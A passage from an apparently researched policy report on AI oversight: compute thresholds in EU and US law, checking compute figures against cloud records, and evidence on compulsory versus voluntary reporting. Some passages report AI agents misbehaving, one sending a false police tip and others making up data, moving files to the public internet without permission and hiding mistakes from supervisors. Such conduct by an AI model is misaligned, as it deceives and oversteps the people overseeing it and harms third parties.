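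| Failed experiments and exploratory runs | Does not count if only the staff learn from them | Not specified |
| Testing the model's abilities and safety | Does not count | Not specified, but hard to describe as training |
| Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from (distillation) | Does not count | Not specified |

Whether the acts apply can depend on how discarded data is treated. Suppose that, instead of using reinforcement learning, the developer had its 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens of practice material and then trained it on the best tenth. Generating the tokens requires only forward passes, which take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24, operations. Training on the best trillion takes another 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 9.84 × 10^25, below the state threshold, if only training counts, but 1.064 × 10^26, above the threshold, if generation also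 counts.

Under the Commission's guidance, a provider that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the others. The state acts do not address synthetic data, so an American developer could argue for counting all 100 or only the 10. Without a sentence of official guidance to settle this, two developers that did identical work could classify themselves differently.

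Excluding failed experiments is harder to defend in principle, since companies learn a great deal from them. It does keep the count manageable, because companies would otherwise have to assign each model a share of the compute used in years of research. But the figure then covers only one model, and the company's total compute use may be much larger.

### The federal return that never started

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies developing models above the threshold, or intending to, had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights from theft. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, presumably because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

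The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed above. At 45% utilisation, it would take about 26 days to perform 10^26 operations.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the department if it planned to train a model or acquire a cluster above the threshold in the next six months. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. A company that had filed before would have had to keep filing for a time, if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify.

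President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, and the quarterly reports never began. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, lists xAI's Grok-3, released the following month, as the first model above 10^26 operations. In Epoch's data, then, no model released while the order was in force exceeded its general threshold. The department may still have learned something useful, because companies also had to report models they were only planning.

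### One regime collects the figure

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classifies such models as posing "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, so a notification may be due before the model has been trained. The provider must report the compute to two significant figures and describe how it was estimated.

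A provider that expects a model to stay below 10^25 FLOP has to keep monitoring its total training compute. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore exceed the threshold a year later through further reinforcement learning.

A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, but it is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations.

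The state acts use training compute to decide which developers are covered, but California and New York do not ask developers to report it in their routine filings. California's transparency report covers a model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in an internal memorandum, and an official who wanted to check whether a company was covered would presumably have to ask for that memorandum.

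| Rule | Threshold | What developers report about compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 for most models, 10^23 for biological ones; separate line for clusters | Training plans and cluster capacity | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | 10^26, and a line for clusters | Quarterly notice of plans, then answers to questions | Never took effect |
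| EU AI Act | 10^25 | An estimate and the method behind it | In force |
| California and New York acts | 10^26 | No figure in routine filings | California's in force; New York's from 1 January 2027 |

The regimes also differ in how they treat companies that modify someone else's model. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used the computing power itself, so a start-up that fine-tunes a very large free model does not count. The EU's one-third test depends on the compute of the original model, which the start-up often won't know and cannot estimate. If the original model poses systemic risk, the start-up should then use a third of 10^25 as the threshold, according to the European Commission's online answers about the act.

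### Does the threshold catch the right models?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, argues that a fixed threshold will therefore miss new models that are as powerful as the older, inefficient ones it still catches. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 by October 2027, an eighth as many.

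Missing a new model is the more serious of the two errors because it can leave officials uninformed about a dangerous capability. Including an old model creates some paperwork for its developer, and an old model that few people use is unlikely to cause many incidents. California's duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models, even when the company is clearly a frontier developer. A company might therefore have to report an incident involving an old, inefficient model, but not the same incident involving a more capable successor that took less computing to train.

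Other critics say the threshold catches too many models and want it raised. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold to spare local firms. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the higher American threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

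Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. The EU definition is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones available, so its threshold should rise as leading developers use more computing. The state acts are meant to address catastrophes of a fixed size, such as more than 50 deaths, so their thresholds should fall if a given level of skill at making weapons takes less computing each year. Much of the argument about "outdated" thresholds confuses these two purposes.

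Distillation is a more direct way to stay below a compute threshold. Suppose a company uses a dense trillion-parameter model to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 40-billion-parameter model on that text and 8 trillion other tokens. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 operations and the training takes 2.4 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, although it may have picked up much of the larger model's skill. The EU guidance doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. One reason may be that a company distilling a rival's model has no way of knowing that figure.

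The effect of distillation on reporting depends on who owns the larger model. If the same company trained both models, and the larger one took more than 10^26 operations, the company is already a frontier developer under the state acts. But a company that trains its model on a competitor's outputs can stay outside the acts altogether. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to produce. However, the definition that National Law Review gives for the final act relies on compute alone.

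A threshold on training compute also leaves out compute used after training. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers increasingly use compute for inference, the stage at which a model answers a request. A model that can reason for longer before it answers may solve harder problems with no change in its training compute. The threshold doesn't account for how many people use the model either.

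### Revision, revenue and capability tests

Lawmakers can revise a threshold as technology changes, but in California this will be slow because any change needs a new act. SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027.

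The European Commission can change the EU threshold but has been cautious about doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a leaked internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Developers have some claim to a stable threshold, since they plan large training runs long in advance.

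The $500 million revenue threshold in the state acts spares start-ups the heavier duties, but it cannot bring in an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build very influential models. The state acts partly avoid this mistake by applying the incident duty to frontier developers of any size.

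Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The EU act allows the Commission to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The act's criteria include test results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the act presumes, but the provider's duties continue until the Commission agrees. The provider generally cannot rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission considers what the model could do without them.

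Tests have weaknesses too. They come late, experts disagree about which ones to trust, and developers that run their own tests have a reason to choose easy ones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should never be the only criterion and works best as a low-effort first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look.

If compute is a filter, the threshold for reporting it can be lower than the one that triggers safety frameworks and audits. A report with one number and a paragraph on method takes a developer very little work, so governments could require it at 10^25 FLOP or lower and reserve the more demanding duties for models that tests show to be dangerous. They would then have a record of the efficient models just below the main threshold, which critics worry about.

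### Asking the cloud provider too

All these rules rely on developers to calculate their own training compute. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cite New York, where non-compliance with an earlier AI rule was widespread. Outside estimates only partly solve this problem. When a developer publishes neither its token count nor its hardware use, Epoch infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. This method probably overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model, because such a model scores as well as one trained with far more.

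Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which need to know how many chips each customer used and for how long to bill them. The cloud companies do not need to know the number of parameters or tokens, but the developer knows both. A regulator could therefore check a compute figure based on the cloud company's records against one based on the developer's.

In the earlier example, the cloud provider would report 60 million H100 hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so an accurate report of that work could not exceed this figure. If the developer reported 9.6 × 10^25, that would imply 45% utilisation, which is normal for a large training run. A report of 4 × 10^25 would imply 19%, which would give an official good reason to ask why. The explanation may be innocent, because the provider's total also includes failed experiments, safety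 tests and running the model for customers, none of which the developer has to count. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding cases to investigate than for proving that a report is false.

Reports from cloud companies would reveal developers that never filed. A cloud company could report any customer whose rented chips were capable of 10^26 operations in a year, and officials could compare the names with their list of registered developers.

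In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist malicious hacking. Because the proposal covered only foreign customers, it would not have produced a second figure for the training compute used by OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cloud companies would reasonably object that customers expect their use of computing to remain private, and that a provider often cannot tell whether a rented chip is training a model or answering requests. Reporting chip-hours would avoid most of this difficulty, since they already appear on invoices and reveal little about the work. A developer can divide its training between several providers, so officials would have to combine the providers' reports.

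The larger gap is that some developers own their data centres. Google trains on its own chips, and xAI built its own cluster, so neither has an independent supplier that could confirm its figure. Cloud companies are not always independent either, since Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon has in Anthropic. For developers with their own hardware, officials could compare the reported compute with chip purchases or with the data centre's electricity use. American energy statisticians have begun to survey that use. Either comparison would give only a rough upper limit on training compute, but a company that understated its compute by a factor of ten would find it hard to account for the rest of its chip capacity.

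## What compulsion does to response rates and accuracy

A developer may ignore the form or skip the compute question. It may also respond inaccurately, by understating its training compute or by reporting no incidents because its staff missed the ones that happened. A legal duty to answer does a lot to prevent some of these failures but almost nothing to prevent others, so a high response rate is weak evidence that the data are accurate.

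| Failure | Example | What a duty to answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | A developer ignores a quarterly form | A lot, because officials can see who has not answered |
| Blank items | It returns the form without a compute figure | A fair amount, if the law makes each question compulsory and somebody checks the forms |
| Wrong answers | It reports two incidents when its staff know of five | Little, unless officials can find out some other way |
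| Unnoticed events | Nobody at the company knows that an agent contacted the police | Nothing, unless the law also requires monitoring |

If an official had ordered Anthropic in August 2026 to list every unauthorised action its models took in July, the company could honestly have left out the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It had not yet noticed the tip, and a bigger fine for refusing to answer would not have changed that.

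A nearly complete set of replies can also be wrong, like the total of zero in California's first inventory of high-risk AI.

### How silence distorts an average

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who do not answer differ from those who do. For an average, the formula is:

bias = (share not responding) × (mean of responders − mean of non-responders)

Suppose an agency asks ten developers how many incidents they had last year. The six that answer had a mean of 3 incidents, and the four that don't answer had a mean of 8.

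0.4 × (3 − 8) = −2

The survey reports a mean of 3 when the true mean is 5. If the agency scales that mean up to the whole industry, it will publish 30 incidents instead of 50. The agency cannot correct the error from the survey alone, because only the developers that did not respond know about the 8.

A higher response rate does not necessarily reduce bias. Suppose a weakly enforced duty persuades two of the four silent developers to answer, and each of them had only 3 incidents. The last two must then have had 13 each. The response rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the bias is 0.2 × (3 − 13), which is still −2. Developers with the most to hide will probably resist longest, so a duty that brings in only the more willing ones may raise the response rate without improving the estimate.

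### The American test of 2003

The best evidence on compulsion comes from household surveys. The American Community Survey asks a large sample of households about income, work and housing, and the law requires them to answer. In 2002 Congress asked what would happen if the survey became voluntary. The Census Bureau tested this by making it voluntary for the addresses it sampled in March and April 2003. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) reports the results.

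The bureau contacts households by post, then by telephone, and then sends interviewers to about one in three of those that still have not answered. It usually wrote on the envelope that the law required a response. For the test, it wrote instead that people's response was important to their community, and explained in the letter inside that they could decline. It told interviewers that the survey was now voluntary but not that this was a test.

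| Measure | Compulsory, spring 2002 | Voluntary, spring 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by post | 59.5% | 38.8% |
| Cooperation by telephone | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Cooperation with a visit | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Final response rate | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| Required questions answered | 94.6% | 94.1% |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* acknowledges that the test was not a randomised experiment. The main comparison is between two different years, so other changes, such as the U.S. invasion of Iraq in March 2003, could have affected the results.

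The postal result is more reliable than the others because it had a control group. The bureau sent the old compulsory letter to an eighth of the spring 2003 sample, and 57.3% of those households cooperated, compared with 38.8% of those that got the voluntary letter. The voluntary letter therefore seems to explain about 18.5 points of the 20.7-point fall, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. Telephone calls and visits had no control group because the bureau worried about asking interviewers to follow two sets of instructions. *Quality Measures Associated with a Voluntary American Community Survey* (Griffin and Raglin, 2011) later compared the voluntary months with the rest of 2003 and put the fall in the final response rate at 3.8 points, close to the original estimate of 4.2.

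The final response rate held up because interviewers visited households, which cost about ten times as much per case as post or telephone. More households had still not responded by the visiting stage, and because the bureau visits only a fraction of such households, it completed fewer interviews. To keep its estimates as precise as before, it would have had to raise its yearly sample from 3 million addresses to 3.7 million, increasing the annual cost by at least 38%, from $155 million to $214 million. In this survey, compulsion mostly saved money by getting people to answer a letter who would otherwise have needed a visit. It also got answers from some people who would not have responded at all.

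Making the survey voluntary had little effect on how many items people left blank overall, but it had more effect on sensitive items. Griffin and Raglin found that the share of complete answers about total income fell from 82.1% to 73.5% when the survey was voluntary, and the share about wages fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. Some other questions got fewer complete answers because more people responded by telephone or in person, when they were less likely to have their bills to hand. The income questions got fewer complete answers whichever way people responded. A question about incidents is probably sensitive too, more like one about income than one about the number of bedrooms.

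### Who drops out

In the 2003 test, making the survey voluntary disproportionately reduced responses from rich households. Griffin and Starsinic, in *Who Doesn’t Respond When a Survey is Voluntary?*, divided the estimated number of responding households under the voluntary method by the number under the compulsory one. The ratio was 0.937 for all households but 0.779 for those with incomes of $200,000 or more. Responses also fell disproportionately among people who had moved within the country in the past year. Statisticians usually worry about missing poor households and ethnic minorities, but Black and Hispanic people were about as likely to be included under either method.

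*Comparison of the 2003 American Community Survey Voluntary versus Mandatory Estimates* (King, Starsinic and Navarro, 2012) checked more than 400 estimates and found that, for most analyses, a voluntary survey would have led to much the same conclusions. Where the estimates did differ, the Census Bureau's standard corrections, which give more weight to the people who answered, generally failed to close the gap. For example, households with incomes of $200,000 or more made up 2.5% of the compulsory sample and 2.0% of the voluntary one before correction, and 2.4% and 2.1% after it.

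A national household survey can tolerate this because so few households are that rich. It would do much more harm to an estimate that depends mainly on the top of the distribution, as most totals for the AI industry do, including computing power used.

### Canada's voluntary survey

In 2011 Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary National Household Survey. Lowenthal's *Lessons from North of the Border* reports that 68% of households responded, compared with 94% in 2006. Lowenthal was writing for a group that campaigns for the American census, but the figures come from Statistics Canada. The agency's weighted rate, in which households reached by follow-up stand in for others that it did not pursue, was about 77%.

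Statistics Canada had expected the response rate to fall, so it sent the form to one in three households instead of one in five. It still had usable data for only about three-quarters of localities, down from 97%. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it does not reduce nonresponse bias if the same kinds of people still decline.

The long form became compulsory again in 2016, and about 98% of households responded. The recovery makes it more likely that compulsion caused the difference, although the form's return also attracted a lot of favorable publicity, which may have raised the response rate.

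### Evidence from businesses

Companies differ from households in ways that could make compulsion more or less effective. *Establishment Nonresponse* (Tucker, Kydoniefs and colleagues, 1998) notes that the employee who can find the data may not be the one who can approve its release, that some companies have a policy against answering surveys, and that sometimes nobody has recorded the information. It also cites a study of North Carolina businesses in which larger establishments and those in more profitable industries were less likely to respond. This could be a bad sign for a survey of AI developers, although the finding about profitability may not apply to the many that are not yet profitable.

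Many companies have a policy of treating mandatory and voluntary forms differently. Mesenbourg and Ambler's *Response Improvement Initiatives in the 1992 Economic Censuses* cites a 1989 survey in which 33% of companies told the Census Bureau that they filed only the forms the law required. Another 21% filed every form, and the rest had no policy.

Reminding companies of the law also seems to raise response rates. In 1992 the bureau began stating on the envelope of its Quarterly Financial Report survey that the law required a response. By the third quarter, the response rate had risen to 88.1%, from 82.2% a year earlier. Among smaller companies it rose from 67.5% to 78.1%. The bureau had no control group, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

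Response rates seem to have been harder to raise among big companies. For the 1992 economic census, the bureau put a similar notice on the envelopes it sent to single-establishment companies. By the end of August it had received 88.2% of their forms, up from 76% at the same point in the previous census. Companies with several establishments had no such notice on their envelopes, though the bureau telephoned the largest repeatedly, and their rate rose only from 79.8% to 81.6%. Both groups had the same legal duty throughout. The notice may explain some of the difference, but single-establishment companies also got a new copy of the form with each reminder.

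Persistent follow-up can partly substitute for compulsion. Bond and Sigman's *Improvement of Response Rates on the Manufacturers' Shipments, Inventories, and Orders Survey* describes a nine-month trial in which interviewers telephoned manufacturers that had not returned a form. Return rates rose by 30 to 40 percentage points among those that habitually failed to respond. That gain is larger than the drop in response in the 2003 household test when the letter stopped saying that the survey was mandatory, though habitual nonrespondents have more room to improve.

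More recent figures are consistent with the older studies, but they don't isolate the effect of compulsion. Roughly a quarter of businesses respond to the voluntary survey of business conditions run by Britain's Office for National Statistics, while most respond to its compulsory monthly surveys of turnover. The questionnaires are very different, so the legal requirement can't explain the whole gap. In the United States, the response rate for the voluntary survey of job openings fell from about two-thirds in the early 2010s to about a third by 2024.

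### Europe's data centres

A compulsory scheme can have a response rate as low as a voluntary one. EU law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024. According to the first technical report on the scheme, only about a third of the data centres that the European Commission expected to report had done so.

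The duty relied on national governments for penalties, and many of them had not yet written the underlying directive into their own law. The Commission also had to estimate how many data centres the rule covered, and officials cannot pursue operators they do not know about. Some operators may not have known about the new rule. The low rate is therefore better evidence about hasty enforcement than about compulsion itself, but AI reporting laws are also new and could easily start the same way.

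The data-centre scheme is probably the closest precedent for compulsory reporting on AI, because it covers some of the same companies and similar facts about computing. It also shows why the number of reports received has to be compared with the number due. If the Commission had published only the first figure, readers could not have known that most reports were missing.

### Ten large firms with lawyers

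Suppose the population is about ten very large developers. The agency would ask all of them, so it would have no sampling error, but a single refusal could distort the total much more than it would in a household survey with many respondents. Petroni, Sigman and colleagues (2004) note in *Response Rates and Nonresponse in Establishment Surveys* that when a few firms dominate an industry, a survey can have a 92% response rate and still cover only half of the industry's sales. Similarly, if nine of the ten developers reported their training compute and the tenth had used as much as the others combined, the response rate would be 90% but the reported total would be half the true figure.

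Statistical agencies usually replace missing responses with estimates based on similar companies. In the second quarter of 2003, the Census Bureau estimated about 19% of its retail sales figure this way. It can estimate a missing shoe shop's sales from those of other shoe shops, but no group of companies is similar enough to OpenAI or Google to give a believable estimate of their incidents. An agency collecting incident reports from AI developers would do better to publish the total for those that answered and say that one developer is missing.

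Because there are so few developers, an AI office could also give each one its own official to follow up on reports, for less than the cost of one serious court case. Petroni and colleagues describe how the Census Bureau assigned account managers to about 1,000 of the largest American companies. Each manager found the right contact, agreed arrangements for reporting and helped with problems. In one group of 54 very large companies, the share of economic census forms returned by October rose from 5.5% in the 1997 census to 75% in the 2002 census, although the companies were legally required to respond both times. Electronic reporting had also become widely available, and companies with such a low return rate would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but the increase is still large enough to take seriously.

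Lawyers make it harder to predict from household surveys how companies will respond to compulsion. Petroni and colleagues report that interviewers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics regarded a "no" from a company's lawyers, president or chief executive as a refusal they were unlikely to reverse. Because most of the bureau's surveys are voluntary, a cautious lawyer has little reason to approve an answer that gains the company almost nothing and might turn up in a lawsuit. Compulsion changes the lawyer's advice because the risk of answering must be weighed against the penalty for staying silent.

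Compelling a few well-advised companies to report will probably produce few outright refusals but many narrow answers. A household that gets an official letter mostly decides whether to fill in the form, but a developer's lawyers will also decide how to interpret each word on it. California officials agreed that the Hugging Face breach was outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI could leave it unreported without refusing to comply. The response rate would look excellent but would not reflect the information that the definitions excluded.

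The size of the effect in the 2003 test is a poor guide to AI because leading developers are much easier to find than households, cannot plausibly claim to have missed a request, and in some cases already answer voluntary ones. The finding about who stops responding when answering becomes optional is more applicable. Rich households dropped out most, and their absence distorted the top of the distribution even after correction.

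### Does compulsion cost candour?

The Census Bureau's 2003 test offers little support for the criticism that compulsory reporting gets more answers but less honest ones. People who resented having to answer could have left questions blank, but the compulsory forms were slightly more complete. This evidence is limited because a complete answer can still be false, and the Bureau compared the two sets of answers with each other without checking either against the truth.

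Workplace injuries are a harder test of compulsion, because reporting them can hurt the employer. Tucker and colleagues note that the survey of injuries was the only compulsory business survey at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its count was still incomplete. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared its figures for Michigan with other records, including workers' compensation claims, and estimated that it missed as many as 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Dishonesty doesn't explain all of the gap, because the survey left out some kinds of worker, and an employer may never learn that a former employee's illness came from the job.

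By contrast, the American aviation regulator hears about the great majority of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, although reporting is voluntary. Airlines are not blamed for these collisions. The two cases differ in many other ways, and a bird strike is hard to miss, but the comparison suggests that how much a report might harm the reporter matters at least as much as whether the law requires it.

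Compulsion can make a count more accurate even if it makes companies less candid. In the earlier example, ten developers had 50 incidents between them, a mean of 5. When answering is voluntary, six reply honestly and the survey reports a mean of 3. If all ten replied under compulsion but each hid a quarter of its incidents, the reported mean would be 3.75, which is closer to the true mean. The compulsory figure would be worse than the voluntary one only if the developers hid more than 40% of their incidents.

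That threshold depends on how much the companies that don't answer a voluntary survey differ from those that do. If both groups had the same mean, the voluntary survey would already be accurate, and any loss of candour under compulsion would make the estimate worse. An agency cannot know the difference in advance, but it has some reason to suspect that companies with more incidents are less willing to report them voluntarily.

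Compulsion is likely to reduce candour less in figures and dates than in accounts of what went wrong, because a false date is easier to disprove than a vague explanation.

Demanding more exact answers can lower response rates. Tucker and colleagues describe an experiment with businesses that had ignored three mailings of a survey about working hours. Interviewers asked a random half for an estimate over the telephone, and asked the rest to find the right person and fax back figures from their records. Significantly more of the businesses asked for an estimate responded. This makes the Commission's tolerance of 30% in compute estimates look sensible, at least for developers far from a threshold.

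If the six developers that would have volunteered reports have their lawyers cut each account to two sentences under a mandate, the agency will have a better total, but engineers at other companies will have less to learn from.

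## How voluntary schemes become mandatory

Governments often ask companies to volunteer information before they require it. Some plan the change from the start and test a form on volunteers before making everyone fill it in. Others wait until companies have adopted a practice and then write it into law, or act hurriedly after something goes wrong. American governments have recently tried all of these approaches on the AI industry, with mixed results.

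### A planned pilot: the energy survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, had good reason to be careful about surveying data centres. In 2024 it used emergency authority to start a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, which also run large halls of computers. Mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and EIA halted it, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In the settlement, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

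Its plan for data centres was slower. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and the area covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres. It used web questionnaires in the two states and in-person interviews around the capital. Each company was to report the energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling of at least one data centre.

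In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the agency would refine the questionnaire after the first pilots, try it in at least three more states by 30 September, and then develop a mandatory national survey (EIA letter, 2026). The White House approval EIA was using for the pilots required answers to be voluntary. Abbey also argued that voluntary pilots were the cheapest way to learn which questions would produce good data.

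Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centres and let each company report on just one. A company with ten sites could therefore choose its most efficient. This would make an estimate of national electricity use unreliable, but it matters much less if the aim is to test whether engineers understand the questions.

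On 27 November EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would run annually from 2027 and cover every data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of about 12,200 hours a year on it, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency would publish only aggregate figures. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the White House must then approve the form.

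EIA did not state in its notice whether companies would have to answer. It can legally compel answers and does so for many of its surveys. But its long-running survey of energy use in commercial buildings is voluntary for their owners and managers, and the new form would belong to the same family of statistics. Abbey's letter is the better evidence that the survey will be compulsory.

Voltgrid News also found no published results from the pilots, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 196 companies answered or which questions they found difficult. Both facts would help anyone commenting on the new form.

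Congress may add a second source of data. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from a Taiwanese business news outlet, reports that on 1 December Congress passed a bill requiring EIA to add computing sites to its Form 861, which electric utilities must already file. Aldern's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* described the bill in late November as still under consideration in the Senate, so it may have passed only one chamber. If it becomes law, EIA could compare what data centres report with what their utilities sold them, much as a regulator could check a developer's compute figure against its cloud provider's bills.

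### Writing existing practice into law

In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a document explaining which dangerous capabilities it would test its models for and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks, and most leading developers had done so by early 2025. A company that broke its promise faced bad publicity but no specific legal penalty.

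California then made the practice compulsory for large frontier developers. SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires them to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Legislators had several existing frameworks to look at. Companies that already pay for a practice often want their competitors to do the same, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law, arguing that it would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety and disclosure.

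A law that makes a voluntary scheme mandatory starts from what companies were already willing to do. SB 53 lists the subjects that a developer's framework must cover but mostly lets the developer choose its own standards. Because the law penalises developers for breaking those standards, a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise less.

California also had much less company practice to copy on incident reporting. The companies' frameworks dealt mainly with tests and safeguards, and included little about when a company would tell a government that something had gone wrong. Legislators therefore defined a critical safety incident with almost no experience of how the definition would work. State officials decided that the definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach, its first big test.

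In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model's goals or actions differ from what people intended. It also disclosed six new incidents from the previous six months, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. All six incidents involved systems still in development, and probably none met California's definition, since nobody was reported hurt and the incidents were far from catastrophic.

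OpenAI chose which six incidents to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how often its agents misbehave. They are more useful as examples of what a company can detect and describe. If other developers publish similar accounts, legislators could adopt the categories that work in practice, as California did with the safety frameworks.

### Reaction to a shock: the White House in autumn 2026

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it on 30 September as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according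 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord committed the companies to finding and fixing safety problems. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that the accord set no reporting deadlines and did not require them to notify regulators. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had also agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither government can pass on information that its own companies have not given it.

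The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system, which Stan describes as an early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The next day, three federal agencies published their voluntary guidance on incidents.

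Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force and is also the director of national intelligence, still sounded tough that weekend, saying Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

By November officials were offering incentives instead. At a White House meeting, they urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. They thought the existing approach might be discouraging companies from sharing important information. Michael was still working with the companies on reporting protocols.

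On 3 December the task force met the six signatories again and agreed on dates. By the end of the month each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

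The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include no date for an incident-reporting protocol. Two months after the White House told companies that reporting was a duty, it had apparently not settled what they should report or how. The task force's recommendations, which may include a mandatory system, are due around mid-February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter.

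The sequence suggests that a shock can bring companies into talks within days, but officials need a workable definition and a legal power ready by then. The task force had neither in October. It is not a regulator, so even a good protocol would be binding only if an agency or Congress made it so.

### How greenhouse gas reporting became compulsory

American greenhouse gas reporting has already gone from voluntary to mandatory. In 1992 Congress told the Energy Information Administration to set up a voluntary register of emissions. The register received reports from 108 organisations for 1994, its first year of data, and from a little over 200 a year by the early 2000s. Organisations could report all their emissions or only the projects that reduced them. A company with rising emissions could therefore file a truthful report that listed only reductions, and nobody could add up the reports to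 get a national total.

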